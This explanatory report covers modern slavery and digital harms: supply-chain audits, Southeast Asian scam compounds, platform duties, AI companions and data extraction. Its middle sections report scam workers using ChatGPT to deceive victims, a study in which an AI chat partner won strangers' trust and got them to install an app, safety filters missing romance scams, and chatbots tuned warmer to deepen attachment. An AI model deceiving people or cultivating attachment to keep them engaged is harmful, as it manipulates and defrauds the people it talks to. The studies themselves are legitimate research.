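### How due diligence works, and why audits fail

Due diligence is a procedure for finding and dealing with such abuses. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, publishes the standard guidance for minerals. For a company that makes servers, the work would go roughly like this:

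1. Map the suppliers, from the capacitor maker back to the smelter and, through the smelter, to the mines.
2. Assess the risks. Ore from Rwanda should raise concern because of the war next door.
3. Act on them, by pressing the smelter to change its suppliers or by suspending purchases.
4. Verify that the smelter has done so, usually through an independent audit.
5. Remedy the harm, for instance by paying for an injured child's treatment and schooling.

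Most companies focus their checks on smelters because there are so few. Global Witness identified eight that processed most of Rwanda's coltan between 2023 and September 2025. All eight passed assessments under the industry's main audit programme, which the Responsible Minerals Initiative runs. Global Witness has evidence that at least four probably processed conflict coltan from Rubaya.

The auditors' main difficulty is that they look at one smelter at a time. If a Rwandan mine could produce 10 tonnes a month and its owner claimed to have sold 10 tonnes that month to each of four smelters, each auditor would see a plausible figure. Only someone who added up all the sales would notice that 30 tonnes must have come from somewhere else. But auditors usually don't know who else buys from a mine, and ITSCI refused to give Global Witness its data on individual mines, citing confidentiality.

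Audit reports indicated that two smelters did not buy from high-risk areas, but Global Witness has evidence that both had bought coltan from Rwanda.

The Responsible Minerals Initiative calls the criticism unfounded. It says that ore can spend more than a year in a warehouse, so an auditor may not have reviewed a recent shipment yet, and that many of the data points predate the worst of the war. Such delays could explain some of the cases, but not how an auditor could detect smuggled ore without reliable tags, chemical tests or total sales for each mine.

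Companies then rely on one another's checks. When Global Witness asked Samsung about Ningxia Orient, Samsung said it had no concerns and cited the smelter's audit. In 2025 the EU recognised the same audit programme under its conflict minerals rules, so European importers can cite it too.

Apple had more doubts about the industry's schemes. It told its suppliers to make sure their smelters stopped buying tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold from Congo and Rwanda. But it did not explain to Global Witness how it can be sure they have stopped when smelters usually mix ores, or why it no longer names its smelters in its reports to American regulators.

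Remedy for people harmed by mining gets the least attention. The companies' replies to Global Witness are mostly about audits, codes of conduct and suspended suppliers. Apple mentioned more support for organisations that help communities, but no company described compensating an injured miner in its reply.

### The law in late 2026

Leo's call for due diligence came just after the EU had weakened its own law on the subject. In February 2026, lawmakers completed a revision that limits the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to non-EU companies with that much turnover in the EU. They also dropped the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so victims must rely on national law. Companies do not have to comply until July 2029. Global Witness wants the EU to lower the thresholds to 1,000 employees and €450 million.

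The EU's ban on products made with forced labour applies from 14 December 2027. It covers companies of every size, and authorities can order goods off the market even if the seller did careful due diligence. But the authorities generally have to establish that forced labour was used, which will be difficult for a capacitor that contains metal from a dozen mines. The ban also would not cover products made with child labour that was not forced.

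American law is tougher on goods connected with Xinjiang. The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930. Under a 2021 law, officials presume that anything from Xinjiang, or from a company on a special list, breaks this ban unless the importer proves otherwise. This presumption does not cover Congolese coltan. In August 2026 the government added 43 companies to the list, bringing the total to 187, according to ChinaTechNews' *US adds 43 more Chinese companies to import ban list* (2026). The additions affect supply chains for aluminium, titanium and battery materials, among others, according to Thomson Reuters' *DHS updates UFLPA Entity List* (2026).

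The Trump administration has also announced tariffs of up to 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 trading partners that it accuses of failing to crack down on forced labour, according to CBS News' *Trump administration imposes new tariffs on dozens of countries over forced labor* (2026). Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* reports that small businesses are challenging the tariffs in court. A tariff on a whole country is imprecise because importers pay the same rate whether or not they have checked their suppliers.

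Britain has so far only promised a law. In early November 2026 the government said it would require companies to act against forced labour, whereas the Modern Slavery Act only requires them to report. Freedom United's *UK promises law for corporate action against forced labor* (2026) welcomes the promise but criticises its scope. The duty would apply to businesses with more than £350 million in UK revenue, probably a couple of thousand companies. A regulator could remove goods made with forced labour from the market in Great Britain, but only if the company had failed in its due diligence. An importer whose auditors missed the abuse could therefore keep selling the product. This is a serious weakness, given how many smelters have passed audits.

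### Is a distant buyer responsible?

In the American case *Doe v. Apple*, filed in 2019, former child miners from Congo and relatives of children who had died sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla. They described tunnel collapses and other accidents at cobalt mines, and argued that the companies had profited from forced labour. They relied on a trafficking law that lets victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from "participation in a venture" that they knew, or should have known, used forced labour.

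In March 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the companies. The judges accepted that the plaintiffs had standing to seek damages, but held that a company does not participate in a venture with a mine just by buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through the global supply chain. A venture requires a shared enterprise, and the companies had only made ordinary purchases from suppliers. The judges did not need to decide whether the children's work was forced.

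This is a reasonable reading of the statute. The companies did not run the mines or hire the children, and if every purchase made the buyer a participant, it would be hard to explain why a person who buys a phone is not liable too.

The ruling could still reward companies for keeping their distance from mines, because a company that invests in a mine to improve it may come closer to a "venture" than one that buys through five middlemen and asks no questions. The five companies also have far more influence than a phone owner. They can demand the names of smelters, pay for tests and change suppliers, and they had years of public warnings about Congolese cobalt. It seems fair to hold them responsible for failing to use that influence, even if they are not responsible in the way the mine's operator is. A due diligence law can impose this duty without requiring proof that the buyer and the mine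 were partners.

### Would a boycott help?

Miners usually have few alternatives, and a boycott takes away the income they have. After the United States passed a conflict minerals law in 2010, many buyers avoided eastern Congo altogether, and Congo's government suspended mining there for several months. The economist Dominic Parker and two colleagues estimated in 2016 that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines, probably because families had less money for food and health care.

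A miner in Myanmar whose brother died in a landslide at a rare earth mine told Grist that he kept working there because "there are not many other job options". Meehan and Dan found that many of the workers had fled fighting or were paying off debts. The two recommend safety training and better ways to settle pay disputes, and do not argue that the mines should close.

The reply is that buying coltan from Rubaya also pays for a war. M23 has killed civilians and recruited children, and the fighting has driven hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. A miner's lost wages have to be weighed against harm to people who never worked in a mine. Global Witness therefore asks companies to stop buying Rwandan coltan until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they check the ore's origin and grade themselves before export.

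That exception makes the proposal better than a general boycott, because honest Rwandan miners could keep selling. The proposal would still hurt the diggers at Rubaya, who did not choose to work under M23. Companies that suspend purchases should help support them, and can afford to. For cobalt and rare earths, where the main problem is how mines treat their workers, buyers will probably do more good by continuing to buy and paying for safer conditions, provided they are willing to drop a supplier that keeps its workers' identity cards.

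## Trafficking and forced scam work run through digital tools

The scam compounds of Southeast Asia come closer to the legal definition of slavery than anything in the evidence on labelling offices or mines. Criminal gangs lure people there with false job offers, lock them in and make them defraud strangers online. Some compounds hold thousands of workers behind high walls and barbed wire, with their own supermarkets and casinos. AsiaNews' *The invisible victims of scam centres and those who care for them* connects Leo XIV's encyclical with these captives, whom it calls "digital slaves".

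### From job advert to ransom

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 19 survivors and collected testimony from 45 more for its report *A Wicked Problem* (2026). According to the survivors, recruiters advertise jobs in sales, restaurants, translation or programming on social media, most often on Facebook, then move the conversation to private messaging apps. They hold video interviews and typing tests to look like real employers.

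Friends and relatives matter at least as much as technology in recruitment. Of the 19 survivors, 37 per cent knew and trusted their recruiter, and another 37 per cent first heard of the job from someone they trusted, who often also believed it was real. Only about a quarter found the job online without such a connection. The sample is small, but in a separate study of 62 survivors, 79 per cent had found the job through acquaintances.

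Education could save some people from trafficking, but its effect is limited. OHCHR recommends teaching the warning signs in schools, and the UN's migration agency, IOM, tells applicants to be suspicious of an employer who wants them to travel on a tourist visa, according to UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026). But nearly half of OHCHR's 19 survivors were unemployed or working part-time when they accepted the offer, and 70 per cent wanted to migrate again after coming home. They needed a safe way to work abroad as well as better judgement.

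Once the workers arrive, managers take their passports and often their phones, watch them at their desks and in their dormitories, and punish attempts to contact their families. Some managers torture workers on video calls while their relatives watch, then demand a ransom of up to $100,000.

Scam money usually passes through bank accounts in other people's names, then through cryptocurrency, and then back into ordinary banks. Managers force some captives to supply their own bank accounts. If those captives escape, the police may suspect them of fraud.

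### The five legal questions

The first of the five questions set out earlier is whether anyone controls the worker as an owner controls property, and in many compounds gangs do. They buy and sell workers, sometimes through online marketplaces. Of the 58 survivors Amnesty International interviewed, 32 said that a gang had sold them, that they had seen others sold, or that managers had threatened to sell them. The women in the Australian *Tang* case were also bought, and the court found slavery even though nobody had locked them in or tortured them. OHCHR concludes that conditions in the compounds "in many cases also amounted to slavery or servitude".

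The second and third questions, about penalties and the freedom to leave, are even easier to answer, and the answers make this forced labour. Survivors describe beatings, immersion in water and days in dark rooms. Many worked more than 16 hours a day. Managers refused to let people go even after their contracts had ended, and made one victim pay over $3,000 to leave.

Recruiters deceived most of the workers about the job, the conditions or both, but a few knew what the job was. One man from Myanmar, who was in hiding because he had joined the civil disobedience movement, took a job in the town of Shwe Kokko even after learning that it involved scamming, since he felt he had no other option. Although he agreed to scam people, he may still be a victim of trafficking if the recruiter exploited his desperation or hid the fact that he could not leave.

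As for the fifth question, OHCHR reports that recruiters have targeted children as young as fourteen.

Some people in the compounds answer no to all five questions. They include the gangs' managers and petty criminals who come for the money. The test therefore has to be applied to each person, which is also the main reason the victims are hard to count.

### How many people are held

OHCHR says "at least 300,000 people" from 66 countries work in the scam operations. It cites earlier reports, including one from INTERPOL, the international police organisation, but does not explain how the number was calculated. INTERPOL itself refers only to "hundreds of thousands" of trafficking victims. OHCHR's figure includes willing criminals, so the number of captives must be lower if the estimate is right.

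UN News writes that traffickers take hundreds of thousands of people "every year". This is a much stronger claim than a workforce of 300,000, which could have built up over several years. IOM helped only about 3,500 victims of forced criminality in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, mostly because few captives get out and reach an agency that can help them.

The trend is also unclear. In 2023 OHCHR cited estimates of at least 120,000 people forced into scam work in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia, and its spokesman warned that the secrecy of the trade made counting difficult, according to UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. In June 2026 a human rights group said that more than 5,300 people were still in scam centres near Myanmar's border with Thailand, according to Memphis Sun's *Over 5,000 people trapped in scam centers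 near Thailand-Myanmar border*. The later number is far smaller, but it covers only one border area.

Counting compounds also misses some of the trade. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes scam centres in flats, small offices and even prisons.

### What raids and sanctions changed

Governments have freed many people since the start of 2025, including some 7,000 who left compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks that February. According to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026), Cambodia says it acted against 972 sites and sent home 23,760 foreigners between July 2025 and October 2026, and that 5,032 suspects are in pre-trial detention. These government figures do not show how many of the foreigners were victims.

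Governments also acted against the owners. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned 146 targets linked to Cambodia's Prince Group, and American authorities seized bitcoin worth about $14 billion. South Korea imposed its largest-ever set of sanctions a month later.

In July 2026 the UN's drugs and crime office said that police pressure had displaced scam gangs without dismantling them. Some had moved to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Crime gangs snare more than $113b in scams in Asia-Pacific, UN says* (2026). The Thai news site Prachatai drew a similar conclusion about Myanmar in *ทุบตึกเคเคปาร์ค-ชเวก๊กโก่ แต่สแกมเมอร์ไม่ได้หายไปไหน!* (2026), whose title means roughly that buildings at KK Park and Shwe Kokko were demolished but the scammers have not gone away.

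Observers told OHCHR that gangs quickly replace the workers they lose, so a raid that frees people may lead recruiters to deceive as many more. Survivors said that managers knew about some raids in advance and hid workers until the police left. Seizing the owners' money looks more promising, because replacing $14 billion is much harder for a gang than replacing its workers.

People who get out of the scam compounds are often in trouble too. Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (2026) reported on some of those the Cambodian campaign left stranded. On 27 November 2026, four days after Czerny's address, Myanmar's army raided three compounds in Myawaddy and detained more than 150 workers. Thai forces arrested another 41 who had fled across the river, according to Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026).

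### Victims who commit crimes

Should those 41 people go to prison if they helped steal someone's savings? UNODC estimates that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, though captives did not carry out all of them. Some captives also hurt each other. Managers ordered one Bangladeshi man to beat his fellow workers, and told another survivor he could leave if he recruited two people to take his place.

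Under the non-punishment principle, states should not punish trafficking victims for offences they committed as a direct consequence of being trafficked. Southeast Asia's regional treaty against trafficking includes the principle, and guidance from June 2025 applies it to serious crimes, including online scams. ICAT, a group of international agencies that work against trafficking, reports in *Forced into Crime* (2026) that UN member states agreed for the first time in June 2026 that people whom traffickers compel to commit offences are victims and that states must treat them as such.

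The principle covers more than the criminal defence of duress, which usually requires a threat of death or serious injury and no reasonable way to avoid it. A captive may message scam targets for eight months without being threatened on most days, because he already knows what happens to people who refuse.

There are two good reasons to protect a worker forced to run scams from punishment. Punishment is meant to deter people from choosing crime, and he had little choice. Punishing him also helps the traffickers, because compound managers tell workers that the authorities will penalise them if they escape, and every prosecution of a victim makes that threat more believable.

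Some scammers who get caught will surely claim to be victims, so officials need to interview people properly before deciding. At present, failing to recognise real victims seems much more common than accepting false claims. Of 6,364 people removed from one zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, the authorities formally recognised only 25 as victims of trafficking. In Thailand, charities have helped about 34 victims whom police arrested after they left the compounds. A court cleared eight of them in July 2025.

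The hardest cases involve people who were both victims and willing participants. One survivor described managers offering up to $2,000 for each new recruit. The principle should protect a captive who deceived a friend to avoid a beating, but a captive who could have refused safely and did it for the money has a much weaker claim. A court should ask what would have happened to him if he had said no. Either way, the people who lost their savings deserve compensation from the gangs' seized assets.

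### What AI adds

The best evidence on AI in the compounds is *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them trafficking survivors. It covers scams in which a worker poses as a friend or romantic partner for weeks before a senior colleague persuades the target to put money into a fake investment. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies. Workers also routinely used synthetic faces in short video calls. Trials in which one worker used AI to handle several conversations at once were less common.

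Gangs may also use AI to find workers. OHCHR reports evidence that criminals use it to search social media for people who seem short of money or unhappy at work, but says that understanding of how trafficking and technology interact is still limited.

Translation software lets a worker defraud people whose language he does not speak, so it could make almost anyone useful to a gang. Survivors range from graduates to people with only primary schooling, which fits this explanation, but gangs may instead have become less selective as they grew. According to UNODC, gangs still advertise for speakers of German, Polish and Dutch, so language skills are still useful to them.

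### Could automation replace the captives?

Gressel and colleagues estimate that 87 per cent of scam labour is scripted conversation that AI could take over. The figure comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so other operations may differ.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten people did so for the AI and four for the human. This suggests that AI can win a stranger's trust. It does not prove that AI is better than an experienced scammer, because the human partners had only six hours of training and the two partners recommended different apps.

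If so, gangs might stop needing captives. Insiders said in the interviews that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI, but this may no longer be true because AI prices have since fallen. The researchers expect raids to push gangs towards AI too, since software is easier to hide than a compound full of people.

But technology that saves labour does not always reduce the number of workers. The cotton gin, invented in 1793, greatly reduced the labour of cleaning cotton, but it also made cotton so profitable that slavery in the American South expanded. AI could likewise make each captive more profitable by letting them talk to more people in more countries. Captives also bring in money through ransoms, debts and resale, regardless of how well they do the scam work.

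Over the next few years, AI will probably do more to increase the number of people defrauded than to reduce the number held in forced scam work. If full automation arrives, it could free people from this work but also increase fraud. It would also give gangs no reason to send their former workers home safely.

### Using AI to find trafficking

Police and charities can also use AI, for example to search adverts for signs of trafficking. In 2017 Edmund Tong, Amir Zadeh and colleagues trained a model on more than 10,000 adverts for sexual services that annotators had rated for such signs. The annotators agreed with about seven in ten of the model's flags, but the model missed more than a third of the adverts they found suspicious. Nobody had confirmed that the people in those adverts were victims, so the model's accuracy at detecting actual trafficking is unknown.

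False alarms become a bigger problem when trafficking is rare. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million job adverts are traps, and that a system catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. It would find 900 traps and flag 9,990 honest adverts, so more than nine out of ten alarms would be false. Such a system could still be useful if a person checks each alarm, but an alarm alone would not justify arresting someone or automatically closing their account.

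Such mistakes already seem to happen. Charities told OHCHR that social media platforms had removed accounts set up to warn people about trafficking, while recruiters kept advertising. They also said the platforms had too few moderators who know the local languages. Better-paid content moderators could therefore help reduce trafficking.

The scams themselves are even harder to detect, because a message asking how someone's day went looks the same from a captive scam worker as from a friend. Gressel and colleagues tested three popular safety filters on romance scam conversations, and the filters flagged none of them.

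### What platforms must do, and the privacy objection

UN guidelines expect platforms to look for and address risks to human rights, but they are not binding. National and European laws go further:

- **Britain:** the Online Safety Act 2023 treats human trafficking as a priority offence. Platforms must assess the risk that criminals use them for it and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk.
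- **European Union:** under the Digital Services Act, platforms must act on reports of illegal content and tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The largest must also assess and reduce wider risks. But governments may not require platforms to monitor everything their users post.
- **United States:** a 2018 law made it easier to sue platforms over sex trafficking. It did not do the same for forced labour, so a man lured into a scam compound by an online advert would have a much harder case.

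These laws work best on public adverts, but recruiters soon move to messaging apps with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read the messages. To scan those messages, a company would have to weaken the encryption or inspect them on people's phones.

Privacy advocates object that this would put everyone under surveillance to catch a few criminals, and that a government could later use the same system to look for dissidents. The man hiding from Myanmar's rulers would have good reason to fear that. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that forcing a messaging service to weaken encryption for all its users was disproportionate.

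The filters' failure suggests that scanning messages would miss most of these scams. If scanning worked, its supporters would have a strong argument, since torture and slavery are worse than a loss of privacy. Scanning could also endanger captives who get hold of a phone and need a private way to ask for help. Platforms would do better to check job adverts before publishing them, act quickly when survivors report a recruiter, and keep the evidence for the police, none of which requires reading everyone's messages.

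## Addictive design, surveillance and data extraction

Leo XIV believes that social media users can lose part of their freedom without being physically confined. In paragraph 170 of the Vatican's English text of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that many platforms exploit people's vulnerabilities and weaken their "inner freedom", by which he means something like the capacity to attend, judge and choose without anyone else capturing or steering it. He also warns about profiling in paragraph 171 and about the taking of health and genetic data from poor regions in paragraph 178. Leo does not call these harms slavery, though Czerny's title may call them that.

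### How platforms hold attention

Most social media companies earn their money from advertising, so they gain when people stay longer. Their apps record what each user watches, skips and returns to, and use that record to predict which of thousands of videos will keep the user watching. The app plays that video next and adjusts its predictions to the result. Autoplay and endless feeds remove the moments at which people might stop, and notifications bring back those who leave. Because the software selects for viewing time and some children watch longest at night, it can keep a 13-year-old awake even if nobody at the company wants that.

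AI companions, chatbots that play the part of a friend or partner, keep people engaged through conversation. The people who rate chatbots' answers for developers usually judge short exchanges, in which warmth and flattery are well received, but users talk to companions for months.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens over a longer period. They altered a language model's internal activations to make it warmer or colder by degrees. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and behaved as though they wanted a friendship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions and asked them to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

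In the first session, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But users of the warm versions scored about 6 points higher on both sadness when conversations ended and desire to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and the two can diverge, as they do in gambling. In this trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones produced one extra such case for every 23 people. The warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health.

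These effects in adults are modest, and wanting a chatbot more while liking it less is not enough to diagnose addiction. The most worrying result may be that attachment peaked with a moderately warm model, not the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that peak.

### The evidence on young people

The evidence about children is mostly observational, because it would be hard to justify giving them a chatbot designed to make them attached to it. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children for four years from an average age of ten, tracking signs of compulsion instead of hours of use. Nearly a third of the children showed increasingly addictive use of social media or mobile phones from the age of 11. Those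 whose social media use became more addictive were 2.14 times as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those whose addictive use stayed low (95 per cent confidence interval 1.61 to 2.85).

Xiao's own university, Weill Cornell Medicine, stresses in *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time* that the study does not prove causation. An already unhappy child may turn to a phone for relief, and statistical adjustments can only partly rule this out.

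Studies of time spent online find smaller differences. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* followed 1,195 pupils from Melbourne. High depressive symptoms a year later were about 6 percentage points more common among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than one. *Time Out*, a review of studies that measured something other than time, found 55 associations with depression, of which 28 were harmful, 4 protective and 23 not statistically significant. The evidence leans towards harm, but there is still no scientific consensus, as Salerno, Fortunato and colleagues (2025) note in *Social support and social comparison tendencies predict trajectories*.

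Researchers studying AI companions have mostly had to rely on what teenagers say about themselves. The review *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) describes teenagers who tried and failed to stop, slept badly and missed schoolwork, including one who could not stay off the website for more than an hour. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, covers similar worries but also notes that companions can relieve loneliness and help people rehearse difficult conversations. People who post about a problem are not a random sample of users, so neither work can show how common compulsive use is. *I am here for you* (2025) notes that young people who seek support from chatbots tend to report more loneliness. That loneliness may have come before the chatbot use.

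### Is "addiction" the right word?

Social media addiction is not a recognised disorder in either of the main diagnostic manuals, according to *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction*. Researchers who favour the term often use six criteria from the psychologist Mark Griffiths, which some heavy users meet: preoccupation, use to change one's mood, a need for increasing use, withdrawal symptoms, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. The term also matters in court, where lawyers for more than 350 families and 250 school districts suing social media companies in Los Angeles compare the platforms to cigarettes, according to Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media*.

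The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood think most heavy use is habit rather than addiction. In their survey of 1,204 adult Instagram users in the United States, 18 per cent at least partly agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2 per cent had symptoms of a possible addiction, according to Particle News' *USC study finds many adults overstate Instagram addiction*. The distinction matters because people can often break a habit by changing its triggers, for instance by moving the app off the home screen.

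Anderson and Wood also found that the addiction label can do harm. Users who thought of their behaviour as an addiction blamed themselves and the platform more, according to Nature Asia (2025). Self-blame may harm teenagers. Stavropoulou, in *Clinical research updates*, summarises a nine-month study of 517 pupils that examined self-blame as one link between problematic social media use and suicidal thoughts.

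"Compulsive use" seems the better term for most of this behaviour, though a few people really are addicted. Anderson and Wood's figure of 2 per cent comes from adults, so the proportion among teenagers could be higher. Calling heavy users slaves could make it harder for them to stop by making them feel helpless.

### Profiling and control

Profiling begins with the ordinary records that phones, shops and apps keep of where a person goes, what she buys and whom she messages. A company combines these records and uses a statistical model to compare her with thousands of other people and guess things she has not disclosed, such as whether she is in debt. A lender may then use the guess to refuse her a loan, or an advertiser may use it to offer her a more expensive one. Her response is added to the records too.

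She may never learn that any of this happened, so she cannot correct a wrong guess. Leo adds in paragraph 171 that platforms control people by deciding what others get to see, which encourages "conformity and self-censorship". A user who suspects that the platform hides certain opinions may stop expressing them, even if it has never hidden any of hers.

Leo returned to this point in August 2026, when he told a group of Catholic legislators that there was "a subtle form of domination when algorithms decide who is seen" (Gioino, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). "Domination" describes what he has in mind better than "slavery" does.

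### Kenya's health data

The data extraction that Leo describes in paragraph 178 often starts with a real service. A clinic, perhaps with foreign funding, records its patients' illnesses, and the health ministry combines the records of many clinics. A foreign government or company obtains a copy in return for aid or as part of a research project. It can then use the data to predict outbreaks or train a model that guides investment in new drugs. The patients' country may later have to buy those drugs at a price it had no part in setting.

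The best-documented recent dispute has been in Kenya. In December 2025, Kenya signed a five-year health agreement with the United States worth about $2.5 billion, of which the United States was to pay $1.6 billion. A separate agreement required Kenya to provide data from its digital health systems for seven years, according to People Daily's *Kenya and United States sign 7 year data sharing agreement*.

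*Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2025) describes the safeguards in the terms. Kenya kept ownership of the data, Kenyan law prevailed in a conflict, and the United States could use the data only for agreed purposes. Kenya was to share totals and withhold individual records "to the maximum extent practical". An American spokeswoman said the data would not identify anyone, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*.

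Maleche and colleagues call this ownership without control. They could not see how Kenya would check what the Americans did with the data or make sure they deleted it. In JURIST's *Kenya's Health Data Deal With the US* (2026), the legal scholar Shirley Genga argues that the basic safeguards were plausibly adequate but did not account for AI, which can help identify people in supposedly anonymous data. If a table shows that one woman over sixty at a village clinic is receiving treatment for HIV, her neighbours could probably work out who she is. Software that combines the table with other datasets could do the same for thousands of villages.

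A consumer group and a senator challenged the deal, and the High Court suspended it within weeks. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal let the deal proceed temporarily because patients who depended on it for treatment could die. On 8 December Justice Patricia Nyaundi annulled both agreements with immediate effect, as ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reported. KELIN's *High Court of Kenya Declares the Kenya* (2026), a notice from the legal charity that Maleche runs, gives the grounds as a lack of public participation, transparency and accountability. By that account, the judge objected to how the government made the deal and did not find that the Americans had misused anyone's data.

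The case fits Leo's description in that the aid was tied to sharing data. It fits less well in that Kenya's government agreed to the terms, tracking disease can help Kenyans, and Kenya did not agree to hand over biological specimens. The American template had asked for 25 years of specimen sharing, according to Devex's *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*. Poor countries can also refuse. Zimbabwe turned down $367 million over a draft that its officials called "clearly lopsided", as Health Policy Watch's *Zambia and Zimbabwe back away from prescriptive US health deals* reported. But a government that refuses may have to find the money for its patients' medicine elsewhere, which limits its freedom to refuse.

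### Is it colonialism?

Leo's comparison resembles the theory of "data colonialism" that media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias set out in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They mean the term literally. Colonisers treated land as there for the taking, and Couldry and Mejias argue that companies now treat human life the same way, as raw material for whoever collects it. They compare terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read aloud to indigenous people who could not understand it. In their theory, data colonialism affects users in rich countries as well as poor ones.

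Critics object that this plays down the killing and enslavement that colonialism involved. The term "colonial subject" loses much of its force if it includes a Londoner with a fitness watch. Data also differs from land or gold because the original owner still has it after someone copies it. In a 2022 response, Densua Mumford found the theory compelling and useful but asked what had become of colonised people's own ways of knowing.

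Couldry and Mejias can answer that they are comparing data extraction to colonialism's taking of resources on a vast scale for profit, not to its brutality. The Kenyan dispute helps them on the point about copying, since Kenya would have kept all its records but might still have lost control over who used them. The objection about rich users is harder to answer, but Leo largely avoids it by applying the comparison mainly to regions with little political weight.

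### Slaves with kindly masters

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a good reason to take the comparison with slavery seriously. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. The slave therefore has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit concludes that freedom requires "non-domination", not just the absence of interference. People are free to the extent that nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will, without having to take their interests into account.

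A company may have the power to steer its users without using it. It could bury anyone's posts, or make its chatbot clingier to keep lonely people talking. Kirk and colleagues showed how simple the second could be, since they could set the chatbot's warmth as a number in their experiment. On Pettit's account, this company dominates its users, however decent its managers are, if nobody can stop them from changing that setting. Because a promise to behave well doesn't solve this problem, users need a check on the company, such as a law, an outside auditor, a right of appeal or a rival service they can easily move to.

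Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who hold that freedom depends on interference, reply that the probability of interference matters more than the mere power to interfere. A slave is unfree because even a kind master may well turn on him. On their view, a company that is very unlikely to steer anyone takes away very little freedom. That is reassuring only if outsiders can estimate the probability, and a company that profits from attention always has a reason to steer people.

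The more common reply is that users can log off, whereas a slave cannot leave. This is a serious point, and Frank Lovett builds it into his definition of domination. He argues that domination requires dependence, and that people are more dependent the more they would lose by leaving. By this measure, an adult who would stop missing a video app within a week depends on it very little. A teenager whose whole class makes plans there, or a shopkeeper who finds all his customers there, is more dependent.

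The argument that users can log off applies to much ordinary scrolling, but not to profiling or data extraction. Logging off does not remove a profile that a lender already holds, and a patient in Kenya cannot withdraw a clinic's records from a foreign server.

People dominated by a company are not necessarily slaves. Pettit uses the slave as an extreme case of domination, which comes in degrees and also affects, for example, a worker whose boss can fire her on a whim. A company that knows what someone will probably watch next does not control him as an owner controls property, and neither does a government that holds a table of HIV cases. None of the harms in paragraphs 170, 171 and 178 is therefore slavery in law.

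### An argument that could connect Czerny's title with his advice

The following is a reconstruction of an argument Czerny could have made, based on his reported remarks and the encyclical:

1. People who cannot judge for themselves are easy to steer.
2. People whom others steer in this way lose some of their inner freedom.
3. The loss of inner freedom is a form of slavery.
4. Formation, which means educating character as well as intellect, restores the ability to judge.
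5. So formation breaks one of the chains of slavery.

Some evidence supports this reading. According to El Catolicismo, Czerny called patience an antidote to the simplistic slogans of social media. Leo writes in paragraph 146 that inner freedom may suffer without silence, study and careful judgement, and in paragraph 170 he asks for education in "digital sobriety". ICLRS's *From Dignitatis Humanae to Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary on freedom of conscience, also links these passages. Christians have long used "slavery" in this wider sense. In John's Gospel, Jesus promises that the truth will make people free and calls everyone who sins a slave to sin. In a passage that the Acton Institute quotes, the Second Vatican Council warned in the 1960s that forces man has made can "enslave him or minister to him".

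The first premise is plausible for a student who believes whatever a chatbot tells him, but it explains compulsive use less well. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warm chatbots no more helpful than the cold ones but still became more attached to the warm ones. Someone can know that an app is wasting her evenings and open it anyway, so formation would have to change her habits as well as her opinions.

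The second premise depends on the words "in this way". Teachers and friends also steer people, but usually by giving them reasons. Influence threatens inner freedom when it bypasses a person's judgement.

The third premise is the weakest, because it moves from a metaphor to the literal word. Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher who was born into slavery, taught that even a slave could be free inwardly. If he was right, a person can presumably also be legally free without being free inwardly. Pettit would add that a slave who is free inwardly still has a master. In the same way, education can make users harder to steer, but the company still has the power to try to steer them.

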